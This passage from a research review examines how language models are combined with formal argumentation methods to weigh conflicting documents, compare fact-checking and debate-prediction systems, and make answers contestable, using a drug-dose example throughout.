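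The same small model already scored 92.8% on BoardgameQA before training and 93.9% after. That test contains contradictory information, but it explicitly states the rules, the exceptions and which sources take priority. The contrast suggests that the model can apply a priority it has been given but often doesn't notice when a new sentence in ordinary prose undermines an old conclusion. That would be another missing attack, as in Pham and Tran's experiment. The evidence comes from one small model and one training run, and a larger model may behave differently.

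### Ranking the arguments in a debate

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested extraction and computation together. It used 19 online debates, with about 13 arguments each, and three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. People had already recorded which arguments attacked or supported which others. The study gave four models only the list of arguments, without these relations, and asked them to rank the arguments by strength. The reference ranking came from applying QuAD, a gradual semantics that preceded DF-QuAD, to the full graph of arguments and relations.

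With plain instructions, the models' rankings correlated only weakly with QuAD's. The average rank correlation was 0.11 on both collections, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It rose to 0.46 on the online debates and 0.35 on the play when the models were given three worked examples that stated the relations explicitly. The models did better on short debates than on long ones.

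The models also relied on the order in which people had spoken. When Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments without changing the relations, the correlation for Llama 3 70B fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. QuAD's ranking doesn't depend on the order.

A perfect match with QuAD shouldn't be the goal, however, because Sanayei and colleagues gave every argument the same initial strength of 0.5. A model that ranked an argument low because it was silly would therefore score lower. The models tested, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, are also several generations old.

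In some prompts, Sanayei and colleagues asked the models to write down the attacks and supports before ranking, then compared the resulting graphs with the real ones. On the online debates, the F1 score was 0.31 without worked examples and 0.71 with three. The prompts that improved the graphs most also produced the best rankings. We would expect this if finding the relations were the main obstacle, but the worked examples could also have helped the models with the ranking itself. Running QuAD on the models' graphs would distinguish between the two explanations.

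### Model or solver

There is a strong case for using an external solver to compute extensions. The trained Qwen model got the grounded extension wrong about 3% of the time, while a few lines of code compute it correctly every time. Solvers also exist for the full ASPIC+ system. Deveci and colleagues compared theirs with a second, separately written solver, and the two agreed on the grounded status of every claim across 11,400 theories. Han and colleagues already use a model to draft the arguments and relations, and ordinary code to compute the semantics.

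A model can still return to the text when a solver does the computation, which weakens one argument for keeping the computation in the model. If a trade newsletter defeats the regulator's register, the solver will carry on, but the model may detect the mistake in the result. It can then reread the documents, correct the graph by changing an attack, and run the solver again. Each change will be on record, so others can dispute it.

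A solver can also explain its answers, an ability that Li and colleagues cite as an advantage of language models over other neural networks. The step-by-step explanations in their training data came from running the labelling algorithm, so a program can produce the same explanations, and they will always match what it did. People may prefer a model's wording, but a model can rephrase the program's output.

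A solver also requires little extra machinery, since a current model that can run code could write the labelling procedure itself. The worst cases for preferred extensions remain hard for any program, but language models have no known shortcut for them either.

Extraction is therefore what limits the approach. The tests above probably understate somewhat how well models can extract arguments from conflicting documents. Most of them use essays, speeches and debates, where it is often debatable whether one remark attacks another. Two documents that give different doses for the same drug and the same patients plainly conflict. Better models than GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also available now. Indirect conflicts are more worrying, as the MAGIC tests showed. Cases where experts disagree are also more worrying, because there may be no single correct graph for a better model to find.

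A solver can show which attacks are worth checking by recomputing the answer with each attack missing or reversed, as in the table. This takes almost no time for four documents. For the patient's question, it would show that the dose depends on ranking the register over the newsletter and the notice over the leaflet, so a pharmacist with time for only two checks could use them on these rankings. It would also show that a mistake about the newsletter's attack on the notice would not change the dose by itself.

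## Whether adding an argumentation step improves answers

An extraction error as small as one wrong attack can change the dose, but whether argumentation is worth adding also depends on how well the model handles conflict without it. Even a flawed graph might help a model that handles conflict badly, while a stronger model might gain nothing from a perfect one because it can already work out the answer from the text. Measuring the benefit requires testing a system on the same questions with and without the argumentation step. Researchers have done this for fact-checking, predicting debate outcomes and, on a smaller scale, recommending medical treatment.

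### The common design

Han and colleagues describe the existing systems as variations on four stages:

1. Build the arguments and decide which attack or support which.
2. Assess them, with scores or preferences.
3. Run a semantics on the graph.
4. Turn the result into an answer.

Language models usually handle the first two stages, and an ordinary program handles the third. The systems differ most in the fourth. Some apply a fixed rule, such as answering "true" if the claim's final strength is at least 0.5. In others, a language model reads the result of the semantics together with the documents and writes the answer, which can contradict that result.

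Some systems use the grounded extension for other tasks. Rashomon Memory applies it to an agent's memory, and ABDA-NL, which formalised the baseball lawsuit, uses it to analyse scenarios.

### Arguments from the model's own memory

In ArgLLMs, a system built by Freedman and colleagues, the model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, without using any documents. In a deeper version, it also writes a supporting and an attacking argument for each of those two, which makes seven arguments including the claim. The model then scores every argument, and DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength. The claim starts at either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own confidence in it.

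The experiments used three sets of 500 claims, half of them true, covering common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medical exam questions. Seven models were tested on all three sets, and an eighth, GPT-4o, only on the medical set. The table averages accuracy over these 22 combinations of model and set.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ask whether the claim is true | 67.3 |
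| Ask for a confidence score | 66.4 |
| Reason step by step, then answer | 68.9 |
| Two arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 61.0 |
| Six arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 62.2 |
| Two arguments, claim starts at the model's confidence | 66.7 |
| Six arguments, claim starts at the model's confidence | 66.0 |

Freedman and colleagues call the performance comparable to step-by-step reasoning, which is fair for the last two rows. But the results in those rows are almost identical to those in the second, where the model gives a confidence score and writes no arguments. When the starting point was neutral and the answer depended on the arguments, accuracy fell by five or six points compared with asking the model directly.

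The DF-QuAD formula explains some of this. With one supporter, one attacker and a claim that starts at 0.5, the verdict depends only on which argument has the higher score. If the claim starts at 0.8, the attacker has to outscore the supporter by at least 0.375 to reverse the verdict.

Better scores might help, but they aren't easy to get. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of estimating them within ArgLLMs and found that asking the model for a number worked better than considerably more complex methods.

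### Arguments from retrieved passages

Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *ArgRAG*, take the arguments from a search instead. Their system checks a claim like this:

1. Retrieve five or ten passages, and give the claim and every passage a base score of 0.5.
2. Have the model label each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and drop the irrelevant ones.
3. Have the model list which of the remaining passages support or contradict each other. Each such relation runs in both directions.
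4. Compute the strengths with quadratic energy, and call the claim true if it ends at 0.5 or more. If no relevant passage is left, ask the model without any.

The test paired health claims from the PubHealth collection with passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and claims by American presidential candidates from RAGuard with passages from Reddit.

| Accuracy (%) | No passages | Ten passages, plain prompt | Ten passages, ArgRAG |
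|---|---|---|---|
| PubHealth, GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 72.2 | 85.5 |
| PubHealth, GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8 | 67.0 | 89.8 |
| RAGuard, GPT-4o-mini | 77.1 | 71.3 | 81.3 |
| RAGuard, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.5 | 71.6 | 80.4 |

GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. The gains over the plain prompt are large, but mostly because the plain prompt did worse than using no passages at all. ArgRAG scored 1 to 8 points higher than the model's unaided answers. Some of that improvement may come from the last step, which falls back on the model's memory when the search finds nothing useful.

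Zhu and colleagues also ran a version without the relations between passages, which helps show how much of the remaining improvement comes from argumentation. In this version every passage keeps its strength of 0.5, so the claim's strength ends at 0.5 or above exactly when at least as many passages support it as contradict it. This majority vote, with ties counted as "true", already beat the model's unaided answers. Adding the relations between passages raised accuracy further, most clearly on the Reddit material, where contradictions are common. The three gradual semantics they compared gave nearly the same accuracy. This is unavoidable in the majority-vote version, because all three raise or lower the claim's strength according to which side has more passages.

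In the drug-limit example, ArgRAG can confirm both limits if every source starts equal. Suppose the model labels the notice and the register as supporting the claim that the limit is 20 mg, and the leaflet and the newsletter as contradicting it. The contradictions between sources form a chain from leaflet to notice to newsletter to register. The chain is symmetrical, so the two sides stay balanced and the claim ends at 0.5, which counts as true. The claim that the limit is 40 mg also ends at 0.5, so it counts as true as well.

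### Accepted evidence as advice to a model

As Han and colleagues describe them, LLM-ASPIC+ and ArgCheck both use the grounded extension and have a language model write the answer. LLM-ASPIC+, presented in 2025, extracts rules and the preferences between them from the text, computes the grounded extension, and gives the result to the model as guidance. ArgCheck, presented at the EMNLP conference in 2026, applies this approach to fact-checking. It collects evidence, uses priorities between sources to decide which attacks succeed, and shows the model which evidence survived.

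Qlt-Arg, Han and colleagues' own method for retrieved evidence, follows ArgCheck closely, but its attacks go from the passage with the higher credibility score to the one with the lower score. The model that writes the final answer receives all the passages, their scores, and a list of the passages in the grounded extension.

One example is the question of whether a very hot pepper burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A news headline described a burn, but the body of the same article, like a correction in *Time*, attributed the tear to vomiting. Given only the passages, the language model answered yes. The scoring model rated the body of the article at 0.62 and its headline at 0.40, so the body defeated the headline. Given the scores and the list of accepted passages as well, the language model correctly answered no. A ranking of publishers couldn't have placed the body above the headline,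 since both had the same publisher.

### The comparison on retrieved evidence

Han and colleagues' November 2026 paper is the most useful test so far because it compares several of these designs on the same evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its reasoning mode off, wrote the arguments, labels and answers. The credibility scores came from a "decision model", which returns scores for fixed options instead of text. The evidence was web pages for each question in CONFACT, sentences about real-world claims in AVeriTeC, and the system's own web search results for DeepFact-Bench. The table gives the accuracy with ten passages.

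| Accuracy (%) | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no passages | 78.56 | 68.00 | 84.00 |
| DeepSeek, plain retrieval | 78.23 | 78.00 | 83.00 |
| Decision model, plain retrieval | 76.27 | 80.00 | 86.00 |
| ArgRAG | 68.69 | 62.31 | 79.50 |
| Qlt-Arg | 80.33 | 77.89 | 82.00 |
| Qlt-Arg, filtered | 78.40 | 80.50 | 84.00 |

ArgRAG scored below plain retrieval on every dataset, by nearly 16 points on AVeriTeC. There it also did worse than DeepSeek with no passages, so the argumentation step more than cancelled the benefit of retrieval. Adding model-generated scores and relation weights raised its AVeriTeC result to 68.84%, still far below plain retrieval.

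This result can be reconciled with Zhu and colleagues' because models given the plain prompt handled the evidence differently in the two tests. The older models in Zhu and colleagues' test became much less accurate when they read the passages, so a vote among labelled passages protected their accuracy. DeepSeek's accuracy barely fell on CONFACT and rose ten points on AVeriTeC when it read the passages itself. For a model like that, three labels are a poor substitute for the text, which supports the objection that turning documents into arguments discards evidence.

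Qlt-Arg, which keeps the text, did better. Without filtering, it beat plain retrieval by 2.1 points on CONFACT but fell slightly behind on AVeriTeC and DeepFact-Bench. The filtered version uses Qlt-Arg only when the grounded extension leaves out at least one passage, and plain retrieval otherwise. It beat plain retrieval on all three collections. It also did so in all three tests with five passages, where its best result was 87.5% on DeepFact-Bench, against 84.42% for plain retrieval. Compared with unfiltered Qlt-Arg, filtering raised scores on AVeriTeC and DeepFact-Bench but lowered the CONFACT score by about two points.

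The comparison did not include ArgCheck or LLM-ASPIC+, the systems most similar to Qlt-Arg. It also did not cover models that reason before they answer, which might benefit less from an added argumentation step.

### How often the semantics had anything to do

Qlt-Arg's graphs have no cycles, so all the standard semantics agree on them and the comparison can't favour one over another.

It also provides little evidence about defence, because there was rarely anything to defend against. With ten passages, the grounded extension contained every passage in 73.11% of cases in CONFACT, 81.91% in AVeriTeC and 93.50% in DeepFact-Bench. In a graph without cycles, any attack leads to a rejection, because some unattacked passage must attack another. So the graphs in these cases had no attacks. The passages may have agreed, the model may have missed their contradictions, or contradictory passages may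 have tied on credibility, which leaves both accepted. Because CONFACT was designed for studying conflicting evidence, its high share of graphs without attacks suggests that agreement between passages isn't the only reason.

The percentages imply about 610 questions in CONFACT and about 200 in each of the others. The extension therefore left something out in roughly 164, 36 and 13 questions. The filtered version differs from plain retrieval only on these questions, so it shows what the semantics contributed:

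| Ten passages | Questions with a rejected passage | Extra correct answers over plain retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| CONFACT | about 164 | 1 |
| AVeriTeC | about 36 | 5 |
| DeepFact-Bench | about 13 | 2 |

The unfiltered version gained about 12 answers on CONFACT. If the filtered version reused the same answers, about 11 of the 12 came from questions where the extension accepted everything and so gave the model no information about which passage to trust. In that case, the credibility scores or the different prompt must have produced those 11 gains.

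On the CONFACT questions where the extension left something out, Qlt-Arg's advantage over DeepSeek reading the same passages was one question, as the table shows. Han and colleagues interpret the same data more favourably. They report an advantage of 8.54 points on those questions and only 2.47 points on the rest, but they compare Qlt-Arg with the decision model, even though DeepSeek writes Qlt-Arg's answers.

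They also varied what the final model saw on CONFACT, without filtering. It answered 78.23% of questions correctly with neither scores nor acceptance labels, 78.52% with scores alone, 76.72% with labels alone, and 80.33% with both. Perhaps a model can't use a label well without the score that explains it. But in most of the 610 questions, every passage had the same label, and showing both gave only about 11 more correct answers than scores alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

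A more precise test would compare Qlt-Arg with the simpler rule of dropping any passage that a more credible one contradicts. This would isolate the effect of reinstatement, which none of the results in the existing comparison do.

### Predicting the outcome of debates

The argumentation step has worked better on debates. Han and colleagues used 2,186 yes-or-no questions from six collections, on matters such as whether a reply on a web forum changed the original poster's mind, which side won a formal debate, whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case, and what Wikipedia's editors decided to do with a disputed page. They removed any statement of the outcome from the transcripts.

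Qnt-Arg, a method for debates, has the model write an argument for or against the proposed answer from each speaker's perspective. In the deeper version, the speakers then support and attack those arguments. The model scores each argument and, separately, how strongly it supports or attacks its target. DF-QuAD combines the scores, and the proposed answer starts at the probability a decision model gives it.

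| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ArgLLMs, deeper version | 64.64 |
| DeepSeek, direct answer | 74.38 |
| DeepSeek, step-by-step reasoning | 75.62 |
| DeepSeek, majority of five answers | 76.44 |
| Decision model, direct answer | 76.99 |
| Qnt-Arg, answer starts at 0.5 | 74.75 |
| Qnt-Arg, answer starts at DeepSeek's estimate | 75.30 |
| Qnt-Arg, answer starts at the decision model's estimate | 78.41 |

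The full method got 31 more debates right than the decision model alone, but it had the advantage of using two models. When DeepSeek performed every step, the elaborate graph scored lower than asking DeepSeek five times and taking the majority answer. But averaging the two models' direct predictions also scored lower than the full method, so pooling their judgements doesn't explain the whole gain.

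Where the arguments come from seems to matter a lot. ArgLLMs starts from a neutral score of 0.5 and gives each argument a single score that also covers its relation to its target. With the same two settings, Qnt-Arg scored 72.37%, almost eight points more than ArgLLMs. The main remaining difference is that Qnt-Arg builds its arguments from what the speakers said, while ArgLLMs prompts a model for one reason on each side.

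The DF-QuAD formula also got more accurate results from the graph than a model did. DeepSeek was right 75.07% of the time when it judged the outcome itself from the whole graph, including all the scores and the decision model's estimate. DF-QuAD was right 78.41% of the time with the same material. This is probably the best evidence that the formal step itself can improve answers, at least for a model that isn't using its reasoning mode.

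The gains came from cases where the decision model was unsure. When the model was at least 80% confident, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 33 new ones. A designer could therefore use the argumentation step only when the model is unsure.

None of this bears directly on the patient's question, because most of these outcomes depend on who persuaded whom. In one example, the side that favoured allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport won the larger gain in audience support. Qnt-Arg predicted this correctly after generating arguments that the other side's emotional anecdotes might not convert undecided voters, which is a sensible judgement about an audience but doesn't provide evidence about the drugs.

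### Training a model to score arguments

The systems described so far use models without further training. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, for this task. The claim starts with a strength of 0.5, and any number of arguments can support or attack it. The verdict is "false" if the final strength is at most one third, "true" if it is at least two thirds, and "uncertain" in between. To train the scorer, they used DF-QuAD to compute the claim's strength from the scorer's output, compared it with the right answer (0 for false, 0.5 for uncertain, 1 for true), and adjusted the scorer to reduce the error. This works because small changes in the scores produce small, computable changes in the strength.

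On 750 claims split evenly among the three verdicts, asking the untrained model directly scored 63.5%, and argumentation with untrained scores reached 58.5%. Training the scorer raised the argumentation result to 67.7%, slightly above the best result from training the model to answer directly (65.9%). On AVeriTeC, the same trained scorer improved argumentation from 40.6% to 46.0%, but training the model to answer directly reached 48.5%. The AVeriTeC figures weight the three verdicts equally, so guessing would score about 33%. Training the model to write better arguments helped much less than training the scorer.

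Training can apparently remove most of the harm that an argumentation step does to a small model's answers, but it hasn't yet made the step clearly helpful. The system also used no documents, so it had no conflicting sources to weigh.

### Contesting an answer

The developers of these systems also claim a benefit that accuracy figures don't measure, which is that people can see why the system gave an answer and change it if the reason is bad. Freedman and colleagues made part of this precise. Call an argument *pro* if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and *con* if the number is odd. The register is a pro argument for the notice, since it attacks the newsletter, which attacks the notice. They define two properties:

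- Base score contestability: raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never raises it.
- Argument relation contestability: adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never raises it.

DF-QuAD has both. An argument's strength rises with its supporters' strengths and falls with its attackers', so each attack along a path reverses the direction of the effect. ArgLLMs builds trees, in which every argument has only one path to the claim, so a change in an argument's score can't push the claim's strength in both directions. In the earlier DF-QuAD chain, increasing the register's score from 0.9 to 1 raises the notice's strength from 0.76 to 0.80.

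A prompt doesn't guarantee how a chatbot will respond when a user says that a newsletter is unreliable, and the chatbot may repeat the same answer more confidently. In one case with ArgLLMs, a user's objection lowered the score of a fallacious attacking argument from 0.9 to 0.5, and the verdict correctly changed from false to true.

The guarantee covers the direction of a change but not its size, and the claim's strength may stay the same. Under DF-QuAD, if one supporter already has a strength of 1, other supporters make no difference. Quadratic energy has stricter versions of both properties. The proof also relies on the tree structure, so it doesn't cover ArgRAG's graphs, where a passage can support the claim directly and weaken it by another route. The guarantee also doesn't depend on whether users are right, so a mistaken user can change the claim's strength as much as a well-informed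 one.

#### Corrections that last

In ArgLLMs and ArgRAG, a correction affects only the case at hand. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system built to make corrections permanent. A model reads clinical guidelines, lists the possible treatments, and builds a general graph for each one, attaching a condition such as "age 65 or over" to every argument. For each patient, the model only extracts the relevant facts. A program then deletes the arguments whose conditions don't hold and computes the strength of each treatment.

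The evaluation of ArgEval covered nine treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four guidelines and 360 invented patients. An oncologist reviewed the rules that produced the correct recommendations. With Qwen3-30B, the best version of ArgEval matched 88.2% of the recommendations, compared with 86.3% for the model reading the guidelines directly, and generated about a quarter as much output. With gpt-oss-20b, the best version did worse than the model alone, matching 84.9% compared with 87.8%. The design is also fragile. Match rates for the eight versions with gpt-oss-20b ranged from 44.3% to 84.9%, probably because a defect in a general graph affects every patient.

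The researchers then corrected a mediocre version that had scored 80.1%. For an 85-year-old with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, this version rated surgery and the longer course of radiotherapy too highly. They clarified two definitions, so that a thalamic tumour counts as unsafe to remove, and adjusted six base scores in the radiotherapy graph. The score over all 360 patients rose to 87.8%, slightly above what the model scored alone.

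This is a large improvement from one correction, but the test exaggerates it. The invented patients cover every combination of a few characteristics, so a third of them have a thalamic tumour and benefit from the clarified definitions. Real patients would vary more. The system's designers also made the correction themselves, using known answers.

The radiotherapy example shows how awkward it can be to correct an answer by changing argument scores. Four arguments supported the longer course, with scores from 0.87 to 0.93, and two opposed it, at 0.80 and 0.85. Under DF-QuAD the four supporters combine to almost exactly 1 and the two attackers to 0.97, so the treatment's final score was about 0.515. The researchers cut all four supporters to 0.75 and raised the attackers to 0.90 and 0.97, which lowered the result to about 0.4995, just under the threshold. A doctor who thought the treatment plainly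 wrong for this patient would have had to change six numbers to move the result by about 0.015. A condition that removed the supporting arguments when the patient was frail or elderly would have expressed the objection more naturally.

### Where the scores come from

A critic can object that the calculation is open to inspection but its inputs are not. Anyone can check that 0.62 is greater than 0.40, but nobody can check in the same way the neural network's output of 0.62. Freedman and colleagues call their trained system's explanations faithful by construction, because the verdict follows from the arguments and scores by a fixed formula. This is true only of the last step. Establishing why an argument received 0.9 is as hard as establishing why a model gave an answer.

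Their own results strengthen the objection. They measured how well the scores ranked arguments of decreasing quality in the expected order, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Scores from prompting the untrained model reached 0.878. The trained scorer with the best accuracy on the balanced set of claims reached only 0.709, so training for correct verdicts had made individual scores a worse measure of quality. Adding a penalty for misordered and inconsistent scores raised agreement to 0.921, but accuracy on that set fell from 67.7% to 58.4%. Accuracy didn't fall on AVeriTeC, so the trade-off between accuracy and ordering may not be general. Where it does occur, a user would be wrong to take a high score to mean that an argument is good.

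A model can also reach a verdict before it writes the arguments. *MArgE* (2025), which combines arguments from several models, instructs one of them to judge first whether the claim is likely true and, if so, to write mostly supporting arguments. The number of arguments on each side then partly reflects a judgment the model had already made for reasons it didn't write down. *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate judge model to settle conflicts between arguments, but the judge is also a neural network and may share the biases of the model that wrote the arguments.

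The objection is weaker against labels than against scores, because a reader can check a label against the passage. ArgRAG gives every passage a score of 0.5 and relies on labels such as "this passage contradicts the claim". Zhu and colleagues suggest letting users correct both the labels and the scores. In their example, a user rates one study at 0.1 and an opposing one at 0.9, which lowers the claim's score to 0.46, so it is no longer accepted. Anyone who disagrees with that result can dispute those two ratings.

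Making answers contestable can also reduce accuracy. The contestability guarantee holds only if the formula determines the final answer. Under that condition, ArgRAG lost nearly ten points on CONFACT, and Qnt-Arg lost almost nine when Han and colleagues applied it to retrieved evidence. The loss varies by dataset. Qnt-Arg came within two points of plain retrieval on AVeriTeC and beat it by a point on DeepFact-Bench. Qlt-Arg avoids the loss on CONFACT by letting a model write the answer, but a pharmacist who reverses an attack in Qlt-Arg's graph then changes only a label in the prompt, and the model may still recommend the same dose.

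It is unknown whether people would use these controls well. The papers on ArgLLMs, ArgEval and the trained system all leave user studies to future work. A pharmacist can probably judge whether a register outranks a newsletter more reliably than whether the newsletter deserves a score of 0.4 or 0.5. This is a reason to show users the ranking and the attacks before any numbers.
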